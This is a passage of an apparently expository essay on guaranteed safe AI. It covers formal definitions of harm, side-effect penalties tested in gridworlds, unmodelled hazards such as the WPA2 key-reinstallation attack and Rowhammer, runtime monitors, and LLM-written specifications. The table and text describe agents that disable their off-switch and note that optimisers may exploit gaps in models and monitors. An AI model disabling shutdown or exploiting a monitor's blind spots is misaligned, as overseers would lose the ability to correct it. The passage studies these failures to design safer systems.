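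A safety property is usually a test on the record of one run, and such a test can't detect this kind of harm. The record of a patient who took B and died is the same whether or not he would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues prove a related result about objectives that depend only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome. Under mild conditions, any such objective will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in how actions affect outcomes, even if the system is retrained afterwards. To forbid harm in their sense, a specification therefore needs a world model that covers what would have happened as well as what does happen.

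### What a clinical trial can show

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. A trial gives one survival rate for untreated patients, *p*₀, and another for treated patients, *p*₁. Anyone the treatment kills would have survived without it and dies with it, so the share of such people can't exceed either *p*₀ or 1 − *p*₁. This gives the upper limit in

max(0, *p*₀ − *p*₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(*p*₀, 1 − *p*₁)

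With survival rates of 50% and 80%, the share harmed lies between 0 and 20%. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that these are the tightest limits the two rates allow, so a larger trial wouldn't narrow them. A and B produce the same trial results. Even the 10% for B depends on who has the allergy. B harms nobody if only patients who were going to die anyway have it, and kills 20% of patients if only those who were going to recover have it.

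The range can be even wider. Kallus describes a website where half the users click a button under the old design and half click it under the new one. The new design may have affected nobody, or it may have made half the users start clicking and the other half stop.

A proof that treatment A is harmless therefore has to rest on a causal assumption, in this case that A does nothing to the patients it fails to cure. Doctors may have good reasons to believe this from knowing how the drug works, but the survival rates can't confirm it. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) likewise notes that, without "strong, untestable assumptions", even a randomised trial can't establish how likely a treatment is to help someone.

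Dividing the patients into groups can help. Suppose a blood test splits them into two equal groups. In one, 90% survive untreated and 70% survive with treatment, while in the other the rates are 10% and 90%. The averages are still 50% and 80%, but the treatment must kill at least 20% of the patients in the first group, or 10% of all patients. According to *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025), two well-chosen groups are enough to reach the best possible lower limit on the harm rate, and two are enough for the best upper limit.

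Proving the absence of harm with such data is much harder. The upper limit is zero only if, in every group, either nobody survives without the treatment or everybody survives with it. Treatment A would meet this condition if a test could identify exactly who was going to die, but few tests are that accurate.

A cautious verifier could use the upper limit. It would then have to assume that A might kill 20% of patients, and a specification that allowed fewer deaths than that would reject both A and B.

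The other option is to choose a definition that a trial can check. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) contrasts counterfactual harm, the kind discussed so far, with "interventionist" harm, where more people in some identifiable group are expected to die with the treatment than without it. Trial data can show whether this is true of any group large enough to study. But unless doctors can identify a group that does worse on B, both treatments count as harmless. A definition of harm that separates A from B needs more than survival data.

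### A default level of welfare

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compare a person's welfare with a default level, *d*, instead of comparing the action with a default action. Suppose someone does *x* and the outcome is *o*, which has utility *u*(*o*) for the person affected. Then *x* harms that person if

- *u*(*o*) < *d*, so the person ends up below the default; and
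- there is an alternative *x*′ and a better outcome *o*′ such that doing *x* rather than *x*′ caused *o* rather than *o*′.

They call the harm strict if *x*′ would in fact have turned out no worse for the person than *x* did.

Much depends on what "caused" means. The simplest test is whether the outcome would have been different without the action, but this fails in cases of what philosophers call preemption, where something else was about to have the same effect. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before a rebel group would have attacked the camp and killed everybody in it. By the simple test, the drone harmed nobody, because the refugees would have died anyway.

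They use Halpern's definition of causation, which lets us hold some other facts as they actually were. The rebels killed no one, because the refugees were already dead. If we keep that fact fixed and take away the bomb, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths. As long as the default is being alive, the drone harmed them.

Richens and colleagues deal with preemption by counting only the effects that run along chosen causal paths. In the drone example, they would ignore the bomb's effect on what the rebels do. Beckers and colleagues object that nobody has said how to choose the paths, which leaves the modeller free to tailor the result.

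Richens and colleagues reply with two stories. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops a better thief from stealing $2. In the other, Bob's captor is about to torture him to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop it, shoots Bob so that he dies without pain. Most people would probably say that Alice harms Bob by stealing from him but not by shooting him. Yet the two stories have the same causal diagram, and their outcomes rank in the same order. Somebody therefore has to distinguish them by choosing the paths or the default, because the causal facts are the same in both.

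Holding facts fixed can also produce false alarms. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier who is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. One will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper shoots the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have worked, so under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, the officer is to blame for a death he couldn't have prevented. A mistake like this in a safety specification may forbid something harmless, but it doesn't permit harm.

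The list of alternatives matters more for safety. Beckers and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, while its driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a fence and injures him, though less badly than the collision would have. If the model contains only "hit the fence" and "do nothing", the car harmed Bob but not strictly, because doing nothing would have been worse for him. Bob claims he could have steered around the other car if he had been alerted. If we add "alert Bob" to the model and he is right, the harm is strict. A manufacturer required to prove that its cars cause no strict harm could therefore make the proof easier by leaving an option out of the model.

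In the treatment example, adding alternatives to the comparison can remove the difference between A and B. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) puts numbers on this approach and compares each action with all the others instead of with one default. About 20% of patients die on treatment A. If the allergy to B is independent of everything else, 80% of those patients would have lived on B, so 16% of all patients die on A but would have lived on B. The figure for B is also 16%, because 80% of the patients it kills would have lived on A. *Quantifying Harm* also allows for weighting the probabilities, which could change these figures. A looked harmless and B harmful only because we compared both with no treatment.

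### Failing to help

Suppose a restaurant customer decides not to tip. The waiter would have been better off with a tip, but whether the customer harmed him seems to depend on the country. Beckers and colleagues would set the default at the waiter's welfare with a tip in the United States, where he depends on tips and nearly always gets them, and at his welfare without one in much of Europe. Richens and colleagues make the same point with golf clubs. Alice doesn't harm Bob by keeping her own clubs, but she does if she works in a golf shop and keeps a set he has already paid for.

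Both definitions can give the answers most people would expect here, but only if someone chooses the right default. The default depends on custom, contracts and ideas about fairness, and people can disagree about all of these. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing it and regard the flexibility as an advantage. Richens and colleagues also leave the choice to the user.

That is reasonable for a person judging a case after the event. But a verifier needs the default in advance, for every situation the system may meet, and a system that searches hard for profitable plans may exploit it. If the default is a level of welfare, an action that leaves someone at or above that level never counts as harm. With a default of £1,000 in savings, a system could take £4,000 from someone who has £5,000 without the loss counting as harm.

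Comparing an action with a default avoids this problem, because the person with £5,000 would have kept it if the system had done nothing. But the default action can never count as harmful, because it is compared with itself. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine, which causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that to judge whether the medicine is harmful, we should compare it with no treatment. But when a doctor with a duty to treat does nothing and the patient dies, Richens and colleagues compare doing nothing with the standard treatment. A medical specification may therefore need both comparisons and a rule for when each applies.

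### What counts as a side effect?

Some researchers have tried to avoid defining harm by penalising a system for changing the world more than its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the system's reward at every step:

*r* − β · *d*(*s*, *s*′)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the actual state of the world and *s*′ is the baseline state. The function *d* measures how far apart they are, and β sets the size of the penalty. They compare three baselines:

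- the starting state, which is the world as it was when the system began;
- inaction, which is the world as it would be now if the system had never done anything;
- stepwise inaction, which is the world as it would be if the system had done nothing in place of its latest action.

Krakovna and colleagues tested these in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent has to reach a goal square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the sushi. With the starting state as the baseline, most versions of the penalty made the agent take the sushi off the belt, because the world can't return to that state once the customer has eaten it. They call this interference. With either inaction baseline, the agent left the sushi alone.

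In another world, a vase is moving towards the end of a belt, where it will fall off and break. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. Under the inaction baseline, many versions of the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and incurs a penalty at every step. The stepwise baseline penalises each action only once, when the agent takes it, and every version of the agent that used this baseline left the vase safe.

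The measure of distance matters too. One option is to penalise the agent if it can't get back to the baseline state. But then breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred, since either makes a return impossible. Relative reachability instead looks at every possible state *x* and averages how much harder it has become to reach:

*d*(*s*, *s*′) = (1/*N*) Σₓ max(0, *R*(*s*′, *x*) − *R*(*s*, *x*))

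where *N* is the number of states and *R*(*s*, *x*) is 1 if the agent can reach *x* from *s* and 0 if it can't (another version gives partial credit for states that take longer to reach). In a third gridworld, the agent has to move a box out of its way. The simpler measure failed under every baseline, because the agent took the shortest route and pushed the box into a corner for good. With relative reachability it always took the longer route that kept the box movable.

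Even relative reachability can take too little account of how much damage an agent does. Suppose that the only things in a room that can change are its hundred vases. Breaking one vase rules out the half of all possible states in which that vase is whole, so the penalty is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 for two vases and 0.999 for ten, so after the tenth vase the agent has almost no reason to spare the other ninety. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, perhaps learned from human feedback. That might help, but designers would then need to describe some of what people value, which the penalty was meant to avoid.

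Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions and computes

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

where *Q*ᵢ is the most reward the agent could collect from now on if it pursued goal *i*, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Turner and colleagues chose the extra goals at random. A broken machine makes it harder to achieve many different goals, so an agent that keeps its options open for random goals will tend not to break machines. In one of their gridworlds, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

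They used five tests. The agent should not push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or stop a pallet on its way to somebody. Turner and colleagues also ran the tests on relative reachability and on an ordinary agent with no penalty. The results, which also appear in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), were as follows:

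| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| Attainable utility, starting state | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Attainable utility, inaction | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
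| The same, but penalising only losses | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |

Penalising gains as well as losses in what an agent can achieve is meant to deter it from disabling its off-switch. An agent that disables the switch can achieve more than one that people have shut down, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage disabling it. But a penalty on gains also discourages useful improvements, as Krakovna and colleagues point out.

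The agent must also look far enough ahead. Suppose shutdown comes in two steps and one of the extra goals earns a point for every step the agent is on. With the discount rate that Turner and colleagues use, disabling the switch now makes that goal worth 250 points. Waiting one step makes it worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch then. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the agent would lose nearly all of those points if it were shut down. A version that compared single steps failed the test, and the stepwise agent in the table passes because it looks nine steps ahead.

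These results come from very small worlds, and some depend on the details of the test. In a similar test with an off-switch, Krakovna and colleagues found that penalties based on the starting state did prevent the agent from disabling the switch. They don't claim to have solved the problem of side effects.

Krakovna and colleagues also give an example of how stepwise inaction can fail. If a system is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Coffee in the car would spill in the crash anyway, so the system isn't penalized for spilling it. An AI that stopped maintaining the machines that keep people alive wouldn't be penalized either, because stopping is the same as doing nothing. A better baseline for the car would be to keep following the road, but somebody has to decide that this is what the system ought to be doing, and Krakovna and colleagues note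 that such a baseline is hard to define for tasks in general.

A penalty discourages side effects but doesn't by itself provide a guarantee. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the size of such a penalty while the system runs, which gives a statistical guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This is closer to what guaranteed safe AI requires, but people still have to decide which outcomes are undesirable.

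### Many people, and people who agree

The definitions of harm by Richens and colleagues and by Beckers and colleagues score the welfare of one person. Most actions of a powerful system would affect many people, often by tiny amounts. Suppose a factory run by an AI system raises the risk of death by one in a million for each of 10 million people. A specification that limits the added risk to one in 100,000 per person would easily permit this, although we should expect ten deaths. A limit on expected deaths would rule the factory out, but it would allow whatever risk it permitted to fall entirely on a single village.

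Kallus suggests measuring the average effect on the people worst affected. If treatment B kills 10% of all patients, and they would otherwise have lived, then half of the worst-affected 20% die because of it. This harm is not visible in the average over all patients, which shows survival rising by 30 percentage points. But somebody has to choose the 20%, and the choice changes the result. Among the worst-affected half, only a fifth die because of the treatment.

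Neither definition has a term for consent. If utility measures only health, a surgeon harms a woman by removing a kidney she chose to give her brother, because she would have been healthier keeping it. By the same measure, a surgeon who saves a patient with an operation she had refused does her no harm. Letting the utility reflect what each woman wants can correct both results. Richens and colleagues use the affected person's own preferences. Beckers and colleagues usually do too, but they allow exceptions. For instance, if a child wants ice cream and a parent says no, they might use the parent's view of what is good for the child.

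Beckers and colleagues consider a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain. They treat the dispute over whether this is harm as a dispute about the right default, which describes the disagreement clearly but doesn't resolve it. A specification could have a separate clause that requires consent, but its writers would then have to define when consent is valid, including whether it counts if the patient is confused or has been misled.

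### Is a complete specification of harm impossible?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that nobody can specify harm completely, by any method. The paper's central theorem is an inequality we have already met:

I(*O*;*I*) < H(*O*)

Here *O* is the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, H(*O*) is the uncertainty about it, and I(*O*;*I*) is how much the specification *I* reduces that uncertainty.

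Young's proof is a sketch. Young assumes that *O* is external to the specification and so contains information that isn't in *I*. A perfect specification would require I(*O*;*I*) = H(*O*), which would mean that *I* fully determines *O*. This contradicts the assumption, so Young concludes that the inequality must be strict.

But the starting point already contains the conclusion. A standard identity in information theory is

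I(*O*;*I*) = H(*O*) − H(*O*|*I*)

where H(*O*|*I*) is the uncertainty about *O* that remains once we know the specification. To say that *O* contains information that isn't in *I* is to say that H(*O*|*I*) is greater than zero, and the inequality follows immediately. Young's sketch doesn't show that this must be so.

It doesn't follow from *O* being external either. Suppose a hospital's ethics board labels each of 1,000 possible plans as harmful or harmless, and an engineer copies the labels into a specification. The board's judgements come from outside the specification, but the specification contains all of them, so H(*O*|*I*) is zero and the two sides of the inequality are equal. Young compares a specification to a map, which can't contain everything about the territory, but this specification needs to record only one fact about each plan. In practice the list would be far too long, and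 the board would overlook things, but Young claims that specification is impossible even in principle.

Young also proposes to measure the gap by asking people to label 1,000 medical emergencies, and takes an H(*O*) of 0.8 bits as a sign of strong disagreement. But if everyone agreed that 243 of the 1,000 cases were harmful and the rest were not, H(*O*) would also be about 0.8 bits. To measure disagreement, researchers would have to ask several people about each case and see how often their answers differ.

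In Young's example, a medical system instructed to minimise harm can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. Suppose that going untreated would harm each of the five by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other patient by 0.9. Treating the five leaves a total harm of 0.9, while treating the one leaves 1.5, so the system should treat the five if the aim is to minimise total harm. But if the aim is to minimise the worst harm to any individual, it should treat the one, because then nobody is harmed by more than 0.3. Even perfect medical predictions wouldn't settle which aim is right.

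When people disagree like this, there is no single true classification for a specification to match. This is a better reason than Young's inequality to doubt that anyone will write a complete specification of harm. A hospital can still choose one of the two aims and ask for a proof that its system follows that aim, though some of its patients and doctors will think it chose wrongly. Young suspects that physical harms are easier to specify than psychological ones, and suggests working out which kinds of harm are least ambiguous. A safety specification could start with those, since hardly anyone disputes that a broken leg is a harm.

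## What happens with hazards that nobody specified?

A safety specification can include broken legs because everybody knows that legs break. It's harder to see how it could cover a danger that nobody had in mind when writing it. In the warehouse, the proof can miss such a danger in three ways:

- The world model lacks a variable. Nobody modelled smoke, which might cut the range of the robot's sensors from 2.1 metres to 1 metre. If a robot and a worker are moving towards each other, they cover 0.7 metres before the robot even starts to brake, and it is still doing about 1.2 metres per second when it hits him.
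- The model has the variables, but no rule forbids the outcome. Suppose the robot's map shows the fire exits. The model then correctly predicts that the robot will stop in front of one, and the verifier accepts this because the specification doesn't mention exits.
- The harm arises below the model's level of detail. The proof treats the robot's computer as something that reacts within 0.2 seconds. If a software update keeps the processor busy and the reaction takes 0.5 seconds, robot and worker can cover 3.125 metres before the robot stops, instead of 2.075.

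Someone watching simulated runs of the model could notice the blocked exit. But no run contains smoke, and the slow processor shows up only on the real machine or in a much more detailed model.

### A Wi-Fi handshake with a security proof

When a laptop joins a network that uses WPA2, a common Wi-Fi security standard, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005, researchers proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure as long as the sender never uses the same packet number twice with the same key. The laptop counts its packets upwards from zero, so it seemed to meet that condition.

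In 2017, Vanhoef, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, described a way to make the numbers repeat:

1. The laptop receives the third message, installs the key, sets its packet number to zero and sends the fourth message.
2. An attacker sitting between laptop and router blocks the fourth message.
3. The router assumes that the third message got lost and sends it again.
4. The laptop installs the same key again and sets its packet number back to zero.

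The encryption combines each message *p* with a string of bits *k*, which is the same whenever the key and the packet number are the same. The result is *c* = *p* ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ means flipping the bits of *p* wherever *k* has a 1. If two packets share a number, *k* cancels out:

*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂

An attacker who can guess one message, perhaps because it has a standard form, can work out the other without learning the key.

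The theorems remain true. Vanhoef points out that the attack doesn't reveal the key or let anybody impersonate the laptop or the router during the handshake. But the proofs about the handshake "do not model when a negotiated key should be installed", and the proofs about the encryption assumed that packet numbers never repeat. According to *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), people had looked closely at the handshake and the encryption separately, but apparently nobody had looked closely at the combination.

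In *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way Handshake Attacks and Analysis of Security Properties*, Singh, Moreira-Sanchez and colleagues ask whether attacks on the four-message Wi-Fi handshake succeed because an implementation breaks a required property or because the required properties are insufficient. Windows and iOS 10 violated the standard by ignoring repeated copies of the third message, and this violation protected them from the attack on the handshake, though not from a similar attack on the key that all devices on a network share.

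*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) identifies three simplifications in the 2005 proof, any one of which would have hidden the attack. The proof didn't model the properties of the encryption, left out most of the counters, and modeled the handshake as a linear sequence, without the steps that let a laptop reset a counter.

Cremers and colleagues included repeated messages, key renewals and a power-saving mode in their own model. They also assumed that an attacker learns the key whenever a packet number repeats. Real attackers usually learn less, but this overapproximation saved the modellers from working out exactly what each encryption scheme gives away. The attacks appear in the model without the patches, but with two patches in place, they could prove that the keys stay secret and that both sides take part in the same handshake. This was reassuring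 because Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Release the Kraken*, had already got around the official fix in 2018.

The new model has limits too. It leaves out implementation mistakes, such as those in some Wi-Fi chips that kept transmitting after a device had disconnected. *Small Leaks Sink Great Ships* (2026) slightly modified an earlier formal model of WPA2 so that the attacker could obtain weak passwords, which revealed another attack that the original analysis hadn't shown.

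The successor standard, WPA3, has a similar history. In *What a Mesh*, Metere, Lilli and colleagues (2026) modelled both the messages that devices exchange and the states each device goes through. They found more than 20 undocumented problems, not all of which lead to practical attacks, in a version of the standard that already contained fixes for earlier attacks. Some problems were deadlocks, where a device gets stuck, and their model of the messages wasn't suited to finding those. The latest standard includes most of their repairs.

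Each extension of the models has made Wi-Fi safer, but nobody knew beforehand which missing detail mattered. Vanhoef came across the WPA2 flaw while rereading code to put off finishing another paper.

### Software on faulty memory

Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have hacked formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. The best-known such weakness is Rowhammer. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, in rows of tightly packed cells. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh every row many times a second. If a program reads one row often enough between refreshes, it can flip some bits in neighbouring rows.

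Suppose engineers have proved that an operating system never lets one program write to another program's memory. The proof holds only if a memory cell keeps its value until a program writes to it. With Rowhammer, a program can change another program's data just by reading its own, even though the operating system does everything the proof requires. The program may even be able to change the table that records which memory each program can use, and so take over the machine.

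Engineers can add the effect to the model. The assumption then becomes that a memory cell keeps its value as long as nobody reads the neighbouring rows more than *N* times between refreshes. The engineers have to prove that the software or the chip enforces this limit, and they have to measure *N*, which varies from chip to chip.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more ambitious plan, taken from Tegmark and Omohundro, in which sensors, memory and processors would come with proofs based on physics and a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. The world model would be a verified simplification of the laws of physics, and the specification would also have to keep the system within conditions where those laws are known to be accurate. They expect this to require an immense amount of computation.

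Even this plan relies on our knowing the relevant physics. Ammann limits her claims to AI systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone.

### People in the world model

People are harder to model than memory chips. A commenter asked Ammann how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, meaning a model that covers everything people might do.

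Dalrymple and colleagues' world model only gives a set *H* of things that people might do, and the proof has to cover all of them. They don't propose to predict what people will do, because they doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and understandable. They also note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

The larger *H* is, the fewer policies pass. In the warehouse, *H* contains every path a worker could take at up to 2 metres per second, and the proof still succeeds because the robot can prevent a collision by braking, whatever the workers do. Similarly, if a DNA synthesis machine makes only listed sequences, the rule holds whatever its users ask for.

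Suppose an AI system gives financial advice, and the specification says that the advice must not raise a customer's chance of losing her savings by more than one in a million. If the model puts no limits on what she might do, her chance of losing them can be anywhere from 0 to 1, whether or not she reads the advice. Under this model, the advice could change her chance by any amount, so even very sensible advice fails the specification.

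To prove anything, somebody has to shrink *H*, for example by assuming that a balanced summary rarely makes people reckless. The proof then depends on a claim about psychology. So a proof can allow for any human behavior when the system can prevent the harm by itself, but not when the harm depends on what people decide to do.

Ammann accepts part of this. She thinks guaranteed safe AI is less suited to problems that depend on what individuals do, unless something like the law of large numbers averages out their behaviour. Suppose each of a million households has a 5% chance of running a 2-kilowatt kettle at any moment. If they decide independently, their total demand will almost certainly be between 97 and 103 megawatts. But if an AI system that manages the grid announces that electricity will be free at six o'clock, they may all switch on their kettles then, drawing 2,000 megawatts. The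 average is predictable only while nothing influences all the households at once, and a system that sets prices can influence them all.

People also change their behavior as they get used to machines. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a self-driving car's test record may stop being a good guide to its performance if other drivers start driving more aggressively around it. Workers who learn that a robot always stops for them may start running across its path, moving faster than the model allows.

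The commenter suspected that the proposal amounts to not building AI systems that can exploit human psychology, or to using them only for tasks where people can verify that an answer is correct and unique. He asked how much economically valuable work that covers. Ammann's examples are electrical grids, supply chains, and research and development. These make up a large part of an economy but leave out most jobs that consist of talking to people.

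### Guarding against causes nobody thought of

Overapproximation can cover a hazard that nobody has named if the hazard acts through something in the model. The warehouse owner may never have thought of smoke but can still assume that the sensors might see only 1 metre ahead, without specifying why. At 0.6 metres per second, the robot and worker together cover at most 0.98 metres before the robot stops, so the proof holds at that speed whether the cause is smoke, dust, steam or a dirty lens.

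If an engineer assumes that the sensors might miss anybody at any time, a robot can never safely move. No assumption about sensors helps with a battery that gives off toxic fumes, because the model includes only positions and speeds.

The robot could also drive at full speed most of the time and slow down only when necessary. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a runtime monitor, which checks for signs that the world model is wrong and hands control to a backup if it finds any. In a self-driving car, the monitor checks whether conditions still match what the designers assumed. If they don't, the backup follows a smaller set of rules and has its own proof, which relies on weaker assumptions about the road.

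Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned in a simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model, so the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most people, although nobody had proved how large the error could be. A monitor could compare the real ball with the simulated one and switch to a backup controller if the two diverged.

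The warehouse robot could keep measuring its distance to the shelves on its map. If a shelf that should be just within range disappears from view, the robot slows to 0.6 metres per second. This should work in smoke that builds up gradually, even if nobody programmed the robot with smoke in mind.

A monitor for the workers' speed would be less useful. The robot first sees a man running at 4 metres per second when he is 2.1 metres away, but together they can cover 3.475 metres before the robot stops. The monitor would correctly report that the model's speed limit was wrong, but too late to prevent the collision.

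A monitor of this kind would not notice the blocked fire exit either. It compares the world with the model, and everything the model predicts is coming true, but the fault is in the specification. If the monitor did raise an alarm for some other reason, the usual fallback of standing still would leave the exit blocked.

Hatfield-Dodds favours monitoring, but says that anybody who really believed in the guarantee would have to find monitoring "entirely pointless". But the guarantee is conditional, so even somebody who is certain of the theorem can have reason to check whether its assumptions are true today. Similarly, an engineer who has calculated that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes can put a weighing station in front of it to check the loads without doubting her calculation.

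But he has a point about the word "guarantee". If safety depends on the monitor, the monitor has to catch every false assumption in time, and usually nobody has proved that it will. In the same discussion, a researcher who works on guaranteed safe AI compares the approach to layers of Swiss cheese, each with its own holes. He says that if people agree with this description, "guaranteed" is a misnomer. That seems right for any system whose model could be missing a variable.

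### How long can people rely on a proof?

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest running an AI system only for a limited time. If nobody has verified it again by the end, it shuts down or goes into a safe mode. A shorter period is easier to verify, and it gives the model less time to go wrong.

As we saw, a proof over *n* steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Here ε is an upper limit on the chance that the model goes wrong at the next step if it has been right so far. For 1,000 steps:

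| ε | Confidence the proof supports |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 90% |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% |

The words "has been right so far" matter. If we know only that the overall chance of an error at each step is at most ε, errors at different steps might never occur in the same run, and the chance of at least one error could be as high as *n*ε. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that is 1, so the proof supports no confidence. At the other extreme, the model may be either right throughout or wrong from the start, and then a longer run does not add to the risk.

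Dividing a run into shorter periods helps only if each renewal brings in new information, such as when somebody walks round the warehouse each morning and checks whether the shelves have moved. Without new information, the risk builds up as before. With ε = 0.001, a proof for 100 steps supports about 90% confidence, but over ten such periods in a row confidence falls back to 37%.

It's hard to know what number to use for ε, but one way to estimate it is from experience. After *N* steps without an error, we can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*N*. If each step takes one second, supporting an ε of one in a million takes 3 million seconds, or 35 days, without an error. That ε is low enough for a 1,000-second run but practically useless for a year-long one. For 99.9% confidence over a year, ε would have to be about 3 in 100 billion, which would take some 3,000 years of error-free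 operation to show. A thousand robots could do it in three years, if future conditions resemble those years and somebody would notice the errors.

Experience is also misleading when somebody is trying to cause the failure. The WPA2 handshake was 14 years old and had run on an enormous number of devices before anybody found the flaw, which made ε look tiny. But once Vanhoef knew how, he could make the packet numbers repeat whenever he liked. An AI system that searches through many plans may likewise find the rare situation in which its model is wrong, as the optimiser did with the harmful warehouse plans.

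Dalrymple and colleagues also propose that the verifier account for uncertainty about the model, for instance by weighting many possible models by how well they fit the data. This helps if one of them is roughly right, but if none of them includes smoke, the weighting can't account for it. For a hazard that nobody has thought of, ε is in effect an estimate of how good people are at thinking of hazards, and the history of Wi-Fi suggests they are only modestly good at it.

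### Looking for hazards on purpose

Safety engineers have methods for thinking of more hazards. One is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and go through every command in it. For the robot's command to brake, they would ask:

- Could it do harm if the robot doesn't brake?
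- Could it do harm if the robot does brake?
- Could it do harm if the robot brakes too early or too late?
- Could it do harm if the robot releases the brakes too soon or holds them too long?

They then look for ways each harmful case could happen. Asking why the robot might brake too late could lead them to the busy processor, and asking why it might fail to brake could lead them to smoke. Asking how a robot that brakes and stays put could hurt somebody might well lead them to the fire exit.

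The analysts can go through all of the robot's few commands, but not all the circumstances in which braking might do harm, so someone still has to think of cases such as a fire.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers harm from a system that has no fault and is working as designed. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers can redesign the vehicle to handle the hazardous scenarios they know about. They have to search for the others, for example with test drives and varied simulations, and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptably small.

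That argument has the same problem as estimating ε, because a long test in ordinary conditions provides little evidence about rare ones. Unusual tests are more informative, so the warehouse owner would probably learn more from a fire drill with the robots running than from another month of deliveries.

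## Can AI write, learn or check the specification?

Looking for hazards takes time and imagination, and the warehouse owner may lack both. A language model could help by translating the owner's wishes into logic, learning from examples what counts as harm, or looking for gaps in a human-written specification. It can fail in different ways in each role.

### Turning wishes into logic

Suppose the owner asks a model to translate "keep the fire exits clear" into a formula. The formula can be grammatical and still mean something else. To measure how often this happens, researchers need a way to tell whether two formulas mean the same thing.

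Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, built a checker for PDDL, a language for planning problems. A PDDL problem lists objects, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that should hold at the end. A program called a planner then looks for actions that lead from the starting facts to the goal. The tasks are simple, such as inverting stacks of blocks or carrying balls between rooms. The checker adds every fact that the stated goal implies, represents each problem as a network of objects and facts, and tests whether the model's network matches the correct one.

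Of the PDDL planning problems that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% followed the grammar and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% matched the task. So in about 70% of cases, a planner could have found a valid plan for the wrong problem. The highest match rate, 34.2%, came from Gemma 2 27B, an open model, after extra training on such tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* gives these two match rates as the range for how often translations into PDDL are correct.

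The range is probably too pessimistic for today's models. The figures date from 2024, and many of the mistakes had little to do with the tasks. The models kept declaring types for the objects, as other versions of these problems often do, but the benchmark's versions have no types. Accuracy rose a lot when Zuo and colleagues ignored these declarations. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* also gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, but it found no study with an error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks. Some tools ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request, or translate a long request in parts, which reduces the errors but doesn't eliminate them.

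Newer work doesn't always measure the same thing. *PDDLCoder* (2026) tests whether the resulting plans run, but doesn't claim that the translations preserve the originals' meaning. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) uses 90 goals written by a company's employees, more than half of them by people who had never used PDDL. PDDL can't express 45 of these goals. The right answer for those is to decline, so a model that always produces a formula gets all 45 wrong.

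### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Mathematics should be an easier case, because mathematicians try to state their problems precisely. Many of them now use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A common test for AI systems is miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems, each written in both English and Lean.

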